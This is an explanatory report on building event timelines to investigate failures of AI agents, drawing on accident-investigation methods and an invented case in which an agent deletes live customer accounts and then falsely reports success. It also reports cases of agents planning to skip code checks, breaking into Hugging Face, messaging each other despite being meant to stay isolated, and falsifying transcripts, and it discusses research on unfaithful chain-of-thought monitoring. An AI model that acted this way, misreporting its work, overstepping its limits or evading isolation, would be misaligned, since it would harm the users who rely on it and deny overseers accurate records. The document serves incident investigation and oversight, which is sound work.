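# Reconstructing event timelines when investigating failures of autonomous AI agents

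## What has to be reconstructed when an AI agent fails?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools to do things like run commands, edit files, search databases and send messages. Sometimes an agent deletes the wrong data or leaves the part of a network its owners meant to confine it to, and somebody has to work out what happened, in what order and why. Investigators of air crashes and industrial accidents have done this kind of work for decades. One of the first things they build is a *timeline*, a time-ordered account in which every entry cites its evidence. An agent usually leaves far more text behind than an aircrew does, but that text isn't always reliable.

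### The agent loop

The agent contains a language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce more text. The *scaffold* (many engineers say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code and not model output.

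*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or asks for a *tool call*, which is one action through software, such as running a command, together with its result. The scaffold carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text addressed to themselves, before they act or answer.

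The AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore ran their test agents in the same sort of loop for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), and found it convenient for tracing. Each action is recorded separately, so a reader can follow a piece of information from where the agent picked it up to where the agent put it.

Each new prompt in the loop normally contains the whole of the previous one, and Codex sends every request complete, without relying on the server to remember earlier ones. So everything the model had to go on at the fortieth step, apart from its training, is in the text that the scaffold sent at that step. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and when a Codex conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a process called compaction. The model then works from the substitute, which may condense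 or omit a warning that the user gave in the first minute. Each compaction therefore deserves its own entry in the timeline.

An investigator also has to distinguish the *trajectory*, which is everything the agent did and read in one run, in order, from the *transcript*, which is the stored record of that run and may be incomplete or wrong. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses "trajectory" for the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning in one complete run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of a run, which is harmless in testing. Even a perfect transcript is not enough to establish the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its run by telling a customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists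 in the database.

### A deletion in eight steps

The following invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A wholesaler keeps all its customer accounts in one database, and an employee asks an agent to tidy it up.

| Step | Time | Actor | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Employee | Tells the agent to clear the old test records out of the customer database | Transcript |
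| 2 | 14:03 | Agent | Lists the kinds of account number in use; the result includes 3,140 accounts that begin with "T-" | Transcript, database log |
| 3 | 14:03 | Agent | Writes in its chain of thought that "T-" probably stands for "test" | Transcript |
| 4 | 14:04 | Agent | Asks permission to clean up "the test records", without giving their number or the prefix | Transcript, approval log |
| 5 | 14:10 | Employee | Clicks "approve" (the human intervention) | Approval log |
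| 6 | 14:10 | Agent | Runs a command that deletes every "T-" account; the database confirms 3,140 deletions | Transcript, database log |
| 7 | 14:11 | Agent | Reports that the test records are gone | Transcript |
| 8 | 16:40 | Customer | Phones to complain that a login no longer works | Call log |

The "T" stood for "trade", and all 3,140 accounts belonged to live customers. The 85 real test records, which are still in the database, had ordinary numbers and a marker in a column that the agent never looked at.

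Together, the eight rows describe an *incident*, meaning an occurrence in which an agent's actions caused harm or broke the limits set for it. The term's usage varies between fields. In *Investigation report terminology*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses "accident" for an event that causes damage and "incident" for one that only could have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reserves "incident" for events in which the use of an agent causes harm, directly or indirectly. The sense used here is a little wider, because it also covers cases such as an agent opening payroll files against instructions and then doing nothing with them.

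Each row is an *event*, one actor doing one thing at one time. NASA similarly defines an event as a single discrete action in real time, such as a pipe breaking or a person opening a valve. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) reprints this definition beside those of other US agencies. Step 3 is an event even though it changed nothing in the outside world, because the agent wrote the sentence at a definite point in the run and the later steps depend on it. By step 4, the agent had dropped the "probably" and was referring to "the test records" as if its guess were established.

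A person could have stopped the deletion at step 5. ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) call this a decision point, a moment when somebody took a key decision or action and had other options. The employee could have asked which records the agent meant. Step 4 is also a decision point, because the agent could have given the number. The investigator may also want to ask about the six minutes between the two steps. The employee might have been checking something, or might have been at lunch and approved the request on returning. ATSB advises drawing a timeline when durations and overlaps matter, and keeping a plain list of events when the investigator wants to record a lot about each one.

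The table leaves out *conditions*, which are states that last through several events. The safety rules of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, define a condition as any "as-found state", whether or not an event produced it. At least four conditions mattered at the wholesaler. The agent's login allowed it to delete live accounts. No document the agent could access explained the prefix. The approval screen displayed the agent's message but neither the command nor the number of accounts. The nightly backup had been failing for nine days, so nobody could simply restore what was lost.

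In *Causal Analysis* (2024), the US Department of Energy (DOE) uses different shapes for events and conditions. Events go in rectangles, ordered from left to right, and conditions go in ovals above the events they affected. A dashed outline marks anything the investigator assumes without validated evidence. On the wholesaler's chart, the click at step 5 gets a solid rectangle, but "the employee read the message first" needs a dashed outline, because the approval log records the click but not whether the employee read the message.

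A *contributing factor* is an event or condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Under ATSB's stricter and more useful test, a factor contributed if, without it, the occurrence would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been milder, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. The approval meets the first condition because the agent would very likely not have run the command if the employee had refused. The broken backup meets the second because it made the consequences of the deletion much worse, though it did not help cause the deletion. The missing explanation of the prefix meets the third because the wrong guess at step 3 would probably not have happened with an explanation. "Probably" here means a likelihood of 66% or more, although ATSB concedes that choosing which likelihood term applies is nearly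 always a judgement rather than a measurement.

A suspected cause can fail the test and still be true. Suppose the employee had handled thirty other approval requests that day. Fatigue might explain the quick click, but the records can't settle whether it did. ATSB classifies such factors separately, as other factors that increased risk, and warns that this classification does not mean a factor played no part.

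That leaves the *root cause*, a contributing factor deep enough that removing it would also prevent similar incidents. A note explaining "T-" would have prevented this mistake but hardly any others, whereas a login without the right to delete live accounts would have prevented many similar ones, as would an approval screen that displayed the actual command. Investigators dispute whether an incident ever has only one root cause. Insisting on one looks harmful here, because a company that settled on the login might leave the screen as it was. DOE keeps the term "root cause" but expects several causes, and separates the action that set off the incident (here the delete command) from the older weaknesses in the organisation that made the action possible or likely. Some national accident investigators go further and avoid the word "causes" in their final reports. According to *Removal of causes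 in final reports*, by the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, authorities in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay have either never used the word there or have stopped using it.

### How an agent's failure differs from a program's

If an ordinary program had deleted those accounts, an engineer would probably have found a faulty line of code and reproduced the failure by running the program again on the same data. Some ordinary bugs are intermittent, but with agents this is normal, because the same instruction can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A rerun without the failure therefore proves very little. If the wholesaler's agent misreads the prefix in one run out of ten, an investigator who reruns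 it ten times still has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of never seeing the mistake, and needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Some of the agent's reasoning is written down, which partly makes up for this. Without step 3, the investigator would see only a search, a request and a deletion, and would have to guess what connected them. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match what led the model to its output. So step 3 is good evidence that the agent wrote the guess, but weaker evidence that it acted because of the guess.

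Transcripts can also be too long for people to read in full. The wholesaler's would fit on a page or two. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had to cover about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a million tokens of English prose come to roughly 750,000 words, or fifty hours of steady reading. A transcript full of code and error messages takes longer. No team can read 1,300 of those, and METR's three investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents.

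Investigators need to read the record of a run, because the way it ended can hide what went wrong earlier. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about tests of agents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The usual result of such a test is only a pass or fail, and a good score can conceal dangerous actions taken to reach it. In the wholesaler's case, anyone who judged the run by its last message, at step 7, would have counted it as a success until the phone call came.

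Finally, many agents can act at once and affect one another. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. A message from one agent may then explain a strange command that appears in another agent's transcript hours later. The investigator therefore needs a timeline with a separate column for each agent, a common clock, and links between the columns.

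ATSB lists five ways of organising evidence, including by place and by statistics, but only two are serious options for agents. A timeline arranges evidence by when things happened, so an investigator can compare each step with what came before it. A *thematic analysis* labels pieces of evidence by what they show and groups the labels into recurring patterns, regardless of which run or hour they come from, much as Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The sections that follow test both methods. A timeline is nearly sufficient for the wholesaler's deleted accounts, because that case involved one agent and one afternoon, but it is much less clear which method suits a case with 1,200 agents.

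## How do accident investigators build a timeline?

Accident investigators piece together evidence from sources that mostly exist for other purposes, and they rarely start with anything as neat as the wholesaler's eight rows. ATSB tells its investigators to look at vehicle recorders, radar, security cameras, mobile phones, key card records, interviews, trip logs and the wreckage. It also asks for evidence of how the same operation normally goes, from earlier trips or from the people who run it. This step is easy to skip, but an investigator who doesn't know the normal sequence can't notice when part of it is missing.

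### The event list

The simplest method is a list in time order. The ATSB considers including the accident itself; changes in the phase of the trip, the weather, the crew's roles and the state of the equipment (including the automation mode); and any action that was unusual or surprised the people involved. Events that reduced the risk also belong on the list, as do events after an impact that made the consequences better or worse.

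The investigator then checks the list for missing events, events in an unexpected order, and intervals that were longer or shorter than they should have been. In the wholesaler's case, looking for missing events is the most useful check. Somebody clearing out test records by hand would probably open a few of them before deleting 3,140, but the agent's run contains no such event.

### One row for each actor

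A list shows events one after another, although several usually happen at once. In the 1980s, Hendrick and Benner designed *sequentially timed events plotting* (STEP) to deal with this. *Methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2002) describes the STEP worksheet as a grid with a row for each actor and time running from left to right. Each box holds a single event. An actor can be a person or an object that directly influenced the course of the accident. In Sklet's example, a stone block falls off a truck and a car hits it, so the block, the truck, the car and both drivers each have a row. The time scale along the top doesn't have to be even, because its main purpose is to keep the events in order.

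The investigator draws an arrow from one box to a later one if the earlier action was necessary for the later one. Three tests go with the arrows:

- **Row test.** The investigator reads along one actor's row and asks whether it needs more boxes.
- **Column test.** The investigator compares a box with the other actors' rows. It must come after everything in the columns to its left, before everything to its right, and at the same time as whatever shares its column.
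- **Necessary-and-sufficient test.** The investigator asks whether the earlier action was enough by itself to produce the later one. If it wasn't, another necessary action is missing from the chart, and somebody has to go and look for it.

Benner (2003), in *Investigating Investigation Methodologies*, sets strict rules for writing each box in *multilinear events sequencing*, a closely related method. Each box names the actor and the action, and records where the action took place, when it began and ended, and the source of the information. An actor keeps one name throughout, because a reader who sees both "prepolymer" and "reactor effluent" may take them for two substances. Benner forbids pronouns and plurals like "the crew" because readers can't picture which person did what, and forbids the passive voice because it hides the actor. For example, "The records were deleted" leaves open whether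 the agent, an employee or an automatic clean-up routine deleted them.

The chart has to show gaps in the evidence. Benner gives inferred and doubtful boxes their own colours, and uses dashed arrows and question marks for unestablished links. To fill a gap, a STEP investigator works backwards from the event on its right, asking what could have led to that event. The investigator often finds more than one possible sequence, and each becomes a hypothesis to check.

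Benner tried the method on a published investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board. The end cover of a tank had blown off at a BP Amoco plastics plant, and three workers died. Half of the cover's 44 bolts had broken, so a technician had presumably removed the other 22 before the cover flew off. Benner charted the technician's action as an inferred box. The distance the cover flew implied high pressure inside a tank that people thought was empty. The official report was inconsistent about whether the cover had hit any of the victims, so Benner drew that link as a dashed arrow.

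Benner concluded that the choice of method changes what investigators find. That may well be true, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one of STEP's inventors reworking a single finished report at a desk. The writing rules are easier to defend because anyone can try them on a case and see the results.

### The deletion redrawn

The wholesaler's table doesn't always give each event its own row. Steps 2 and 6 each combine an action by the agent with the database's response, and step 4 leaves out the approval screen that displayed the agent's message. Listing these events separately turns the eight steps into eleven recorded events. The chart below adds two inferred events, marked with question marks. The numbers after each arrow are the earlier events that the box depends on, and a question mark there means the link is doubtful.

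| Actor | 14:02 | 14:03 | 14:04–14:09 | 14:10 | 14:11–16:39 | 16:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | | **2.** Asks the database for the kinds of account number (← 1) **4.** Writes that "T-" probably stands for "test" (← 3) | **5.** Requests permission to clean up "the test records" (← 1) | **9.** Sends a command to delete every "T-" account (← 4?, 8) | **11.** Reports that the test records are gone (← 10) | |
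| Tool: database | | **3.** Returns a list that includes 3,140 "T-" accounts (← 2) | | **10.** Deletes 3,140 accounts (← 9) | | |
| Tool: approval screen | | | **6.** Displays the agent's message (← 5) | | | |
| Person: employee | **1.** Tells the agent to clear out the old test records | | **7?** Reads the message (← 6) | **8.** Clicks "approve" (← 6, 7?) | | |
| Person: customer | | | | | **12?** Tries to log in | **13.** Phones to complain (← 10, 12?) |

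The click at 8 was necessary for the deletion but not sufficient. If the agent had identified the right records, the same click would have removed 85 test records and nothing else. So box 9 needs another arrow, from the guess at 4. That arrow gets a question mark because the guess may not have led to the command.

The database's row is empty from 14:04 to 14:09. While the request was waiting, neither the agent nor the employee looked up the information that would have corrected the guess, though it was in the database the whole time. This was hard to notice in the original table because it was a list, with no empty cells to show the gap.

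### Events and conditions

An events and conditions chart can show conditions such as a failing backup or a login with too many rights, which a chart of events alone leaves out. The US Department of Energy's version puts events in rectangles and conditions in ovals. Under the department's rules, which Sklet reproduces, the investigator describes each event with one noun and one active verb, and adds quantities and times where they are known. Each event should follow from the events and conditions just before it. The main events form one line across the chart, and contributing events form secondary lines.

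Dodshon's *Enhancing an investigators tool kit* applies both kinds of chart to the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 miners. The plain sequence of events exposed confusion. The number of miners believed to be underground kept changing for about a day, and two teams came out up to an hour after the explosion because nobody had notified them. But the sequence didn't show why methane had built up undetected. To explain that, Dodshon needed to include conditions: the airflow near the cutting machine passed under the gas monitor instead of over it, miners weren't using their handheld monitors as required, and roof falls had restricted access to a place where somebody should have been testing for gas.

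Benner distrusts conditions because investigators choose them at their own discretion and can write them vaguely. Multilinear events sequencing requires the investigator to keep asking which earlier actions produced a condition. At the wholesaler, "the login could delete live accounts" would become a box recording that a named administrator granted that right on a particular day. This is an improvement where the evidence exists, because the administrator presumably had a reason that may still apply to other logins. It works less well for the missing explanation of "T-", because a box for an action that nobody took would be artificial. For agent failures, it seems best to convert a condition into events unless it existed because nobody acted.

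### Where the timeline starts and stops

In STEP, an accident begins with the action that turned an ordinary process into an accident process, and ends with the last harmful event connected to it. According to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the sequence should go back far enough to include the significant events before the accident. Neither rule helps much in choosing where to start, because an investigator needs some idea of the explanation to judge which early events were significant.

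Where a timeline begins affects which causes it shows, as in the 2019 explosion at the AB Specialty Silicones factory in Illinois. *Incident Investigation*, a worked example from the consultancy Human Reliability, puts the events into STEP rows. An operator making the second of two batches mistook a drum of potassium hydroxide for an ingredient and added it to the tank. The mixture released hydrogen, which exploded and killed four employees. A timeline that began with the second batch would show little more than the operator's mistake. It would have to begin with the first batch, a day earlier, to show why the drum was there. An operator had fetched potassium hydroxide to correct that batch's acidity, and nobody had put the leftover drums away.

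There is always an earlier event, however, and an investigator who knows the outcome will usually find one that looks like a mistake (hindsight bias). Sklet observes that over several decades investigations have traced causes further back, from errors by front-line workers to weaknesses in government policy. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen therefore argued that investigators need "stop rules". The psychologist James Reason proposed stopping where the causes are no longer controllable, so the stopping point depends on who is investigating. A company should trace causes back into its own management, and a public commission should also examine the regulations.

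By the same rule, the wholesaler's own investigation would go back to the decision to give the agent that login, while the company that developed the model could go back to its training. The drawback is that a company investigating itself decides what it could have controlled. Sklet cites Andrew Hopkins, who studied the inquiry into the Longford accident in Australia and found that self-interest was one of the principles used to select causes there, alongside prevention and legal liability. If investigators state why they chose a starting point, outsiders can at least dispute the reason. A reasonable test, from ATSB's checklists, is whether a longer timeframe would give a better understanding of what happened or of its context.

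Investigators also have to decide where the timeline ends. The wholesaler's data was gone by 14:10, but the agent's false report at 14:11 belongs in the timeline because it gave the employee no reason to check. The company learned of the loss from a customer almost two and a half hours later.

### Facts before analysis

Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation governs how countries investigate air accidents. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (IATA and IFALPA, 2026) lists the four parts of a final report: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The timeline belongs in the factual part, as the "history of the flight". ICAO wants this history to let a reader understand how the accident happened, without analysing why. Investigators discuss the significance of each fact only in the analysis, which can't introduce new facts. In an investigation of an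 AI agent's failure, "the employee clicked 'approve' at 14:10" would go in the history, whereas "the employee approved the request without checking it" is an interpretation and would go in the analysis.

Investigators can publish the established facts long before they can explain them. After an accident that attracts heightened public attention, the investigating authority should do so within thirty days. The target for the final report is twelve months, but ICAO cites a review of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 in which only a quarter of the published final reports came out within a year.

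The separation also makes the reasoning easier to check, because a reader who rejects the explanation can start again from the same facts. ICAO requires investigators to test each hypothesis against the evidence, explain why they reject any, and address conflicting evidence openly. Investigators can't call something likely in the analysis and then certain in the conclusions. They also record unresolved questions as findings, for example that they could not establish which of two pilots was flying.

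Fact and analysis aren't perfectly separate, though. The factual part contains only what is essential to the analysis and what follows from it, so somebody has already judged what matters. ICAO partly addresses this by requiring the specialist groups whose reports feed into the final one to include all the relevant facts, whether or not they consider them significant. Hendrick and Benner wanted investigators to finish describing an accident before attributing any cause, but Sklet calls this debatable, since some methods involve looking for causes from the start. Even in STEP, every arrow is a small causal claim. To keep description separate from causal claims, an investigator could put the boxes in the factual history and the arrows in the analysis.

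### Tempe: a timeline of what a machine perceived

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. It was dark and the woman was not at a crosswalk, so the outcome alone suggests that the sensors and the operator both failed to detect her in time. Video from the car seems to support this, because she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact.

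The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber for a playback of the recorded sensor data and built a timeline from it. The timeline appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and, with small changes, in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table below combines the timeline with the operator's movements, which investigators took mainly from a camera inside the car. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

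| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the pedestrian | Path the system predicted for her | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
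| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| about 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

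The timeline rules out a failure to detect the woman, because the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system failed to work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the type of object and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. After most changes, it therefore treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would travel along it. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned a route around a stationary object, and 0.3 seconds later that route was no longer possible.

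A separate problem arose in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second, because it worried about violent braking after false alarms. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave no alert when that second began, and she was still looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had already looked up by the time the alert sounded. Timing the software's and the operator's actions on the same clock shows that the system relied on her to respond to an emergency before alerting her to it, which a separate account of either could easily miss.

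After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and stopped suppressing the brakes. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of the software. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result is consistent with the NTSB's account, but the new version contained other changes, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

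The NTSB's report on this road accident followed the same order as an aviation report, with the timeline among the facts and the judgements later. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A reader who thinks Uber's design should have been listed first can use the same table to argue for that.

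The table also helps to catch mistakes. In the prose of the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system first classifies the woman as "other", but the table beside it lists a radar-based classification of "vehicle" 0.4 seconds earlier. According to a note to the table, a communication delay makes it unclear from the data whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

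Hendrick and Benner counted a mental action as an event only if the actor was a person. The NTSB in effect extended this to a machine, which makes Tempe the closest precedent here for the box in which the wholesaler's agent writes that "T-" probably stands for "test". The Tempe entries are stronger evidence because the driving system calculated its predictions from the classifications they record, whereas an agent's chain of thought may not reflect what produced its next action. But the classifications came from Uber's own records. NTSB investigators checked the car's movements against data from separate modules made by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and found them consistent, but those modules did not record how the system had classified the woman.

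## What records does an agent leave, and how far can they be trusted?

Only Uber's own records showed how its software had classified the pedestrian in Tempe. Evidence about agents often has the same weakness of coming only from the system under investigation. A mail server can confirm that an agent sent an email, but usually only the agent's own transcript contains a reason for sending it. An investigator therefore needs to know who or what wrote each record and who could have changed it afterwards.

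### OpenClaw: what an agent leaves on a disk

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, send emails and carry out scheduled tasks unattended. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what traces it leaves. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the whole disk after each action, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They also read the source code to interpret the files.

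They divide an examination into phases. The investigator first uses the agent's settings, permissions and model to establish what it was and what it could do. The next phases recover what the agent knew, what it and its users wrote to each other, and what it did, in that order. The investigator interprets this evidence only in the last phase, called attribution, by tracing each important action back to a user's message, a stored memory, a schedule or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then classifies the action as directly instructed, interpretively derived from an ambiguous instruction, autonomously initiated, or indeterminate.

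The wholesaler's deletion was interpretively derived, because the employee asked for the test records to be deleted and the agent decided which records those were. Scheduled tasks are harder to classify because they start without a message from anyone, but a person may have set up the schedule months earlier.

Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave the same way twice, even when they fixed every setting they controlled. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who checked only the scheduler could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request. Settings files and folder layouts, which ordinary code produces, were the same every time.

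The study covers only the disk contents of one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. Other agents may leave less evidence. An earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of actions. According to Gruber and Hilgert, AutoGen's runtime logging had fallen out of use, and the examiners had not treated reasoning as a category of evidence.

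### Transcripts, tool calls and outside logs

OpenClaw's transcripts were the richest source. They contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, any reasoning text the model's provider returned, and the tool calls. Each call has an identifier that also appears beside its result and in the program's runtime log. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, a person or program may have edited the transcript.

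A tool-call record shows which request the scaffold passed on and which reply it received, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own description. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when the request it sent named Ashburn. They propose capturing tool requests, shell commands and file changes separately, in a log that the agent can't modify, and scoring how well the agent's account matches that log. The comparison can reveal actions that the agent omitted or made up, but not false reasons for actions it took. They have not yet published full results for this method.

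Agents can falsify records that they can reach (the OpenAI transcripts contained falsified outputs as well as gaps), so investigators need to check those records against logs from systems the agent doesn't control. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file without the protection that operating systems give their own logs. At the wholesaler, the database log would be the independent record if the agent's login couldn't edit it.

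An outside log can still have gaps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. To test completeness, the investigator needs a second record from a point that every relevant action must pass through, such as the gateway that handles all outgoing email, and has to check that each entry in either record has a match in the other. This check would still miss an action that bypassed both records.

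### Settings, memory and model version

Settings show only what an agent could do. OpenClaw backs up its settings, so an investigator can use the last backup from before the incident to approximate the settings in force at the time. Memory files are harder to date. OpenClaw uses them to keep notes on its user's projects and preferences, and they change as it works. The transcript preserves a file's contents when the agent reads or edits it through a tool, but it doesn't record edits the user makes directly.

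OpenClaw also never stores the complete text it assembles for the model at each step, so the investigator has to approximate that text from the messages, memory files and settings.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the model's exact version. They also want developers to log what changed between versions and share those logs with investigators on request. Two transcripts that both name GPT-4o could come from models that behaved quite differently, because an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, matters just as much. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the users' messages would not have explained why.

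### Messages and approvals

When OpenClaw delegates part of a task, it starts a *subagent*, a helper with its own transcript. The main agent's instructions appear in that transcript under the label "user", so an investigator who reads only the subagent's transcript may blame a person for instructions the main agent wrote. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent, which shows who gave the instructions. Matching the two transcripts can prove that a message arrived, but not that the recipient acted because of it.

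Chat records don't always show what each person could see. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user and leaves out the reasoning and tool call details, so a warning in the stored transcript may never have reached the user's screen.

Records of approval need similar care. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent emails a document to a press address, and its log contains a confirmation under an employee's account. The mail gateway confirms the delivery. But the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission covering that recipient and document. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. The confirmation shows only that the chat interface registered approval under the employee's account.

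The wholesaler's approval log has the same weakness, because nothing in it ties the employee's click to a command that deletes every "T-" account.

### The chain of thought as testimony

An investigator should compare a chain of thought with the other evidence before relying on it, because it may accurately describe one influence on the agent's behavior and omit another.

The investigator also needs to know which version of the statement they have. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. A summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return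 summaries instead of the raw text. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but a summary of the wholesaler's step 3 could easily have left out the word "probably".

A model's reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, keeping the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The exact figures depend on the scoring method, as three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart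 on the same 10,276 cases.

Final answers are worse evidence than the reasoning behind them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer didn't, while the opposite happened in only 0.5%. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. These are keyword counts, so a mention doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning admitted that the hint decided the answer. Still, an investigator who has only the agent's closing report to the user is missing a lot of evidence.

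*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, because a step-by-step narrative can't include everything a model computes. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) adds that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR tried harder hints, such as an email exchange in which the answer depended on solving a brainteaser. Among 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the hint, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed how it worked the hint out. In a broader test that included easy hints, another model read the reasoning without seeing the hint and detected its use 99.3% of the time, with false alarms in 3.8% of the runs that had no hint. METR had used an unnatural prompt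 to make the models rely on the hints, which may also have made them mention the hints more often.

An agent that spends hours working towards a goal will probably have to do much of its planning in writing, which is encouraging for investigators. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a specially trained model, reasoning generally became easier to monitor as agent runs grew longer.

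Needing to reason doesn't guarantee that every influence appears in the text, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models a hard medical-diagnosis task. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a particular fact about the patient. If it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers:

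(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to reason about other parts of a problem while a simple fact influences the answer in a single step. They expect reasoning to reveal a factor reliably only if the model has to think about that factor for many steps in a row, but they haven't tested this. Their method gives a rate across many runs, so it can't show whether the patient's sex influenced any particular diagnosis.

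An investigator can therefore treat a plan as strong evidence if the agent develops it over many steps and then carries it out in its tool calls. But if the agent doesn't mention a quick influence, such as a misleading file name, that proves very little. The wholesaler's investigator was lucky to find step 3, because the model could have taken "T-" to mean "test" without writing that down.

### Checkpoints, traces and reasoning records

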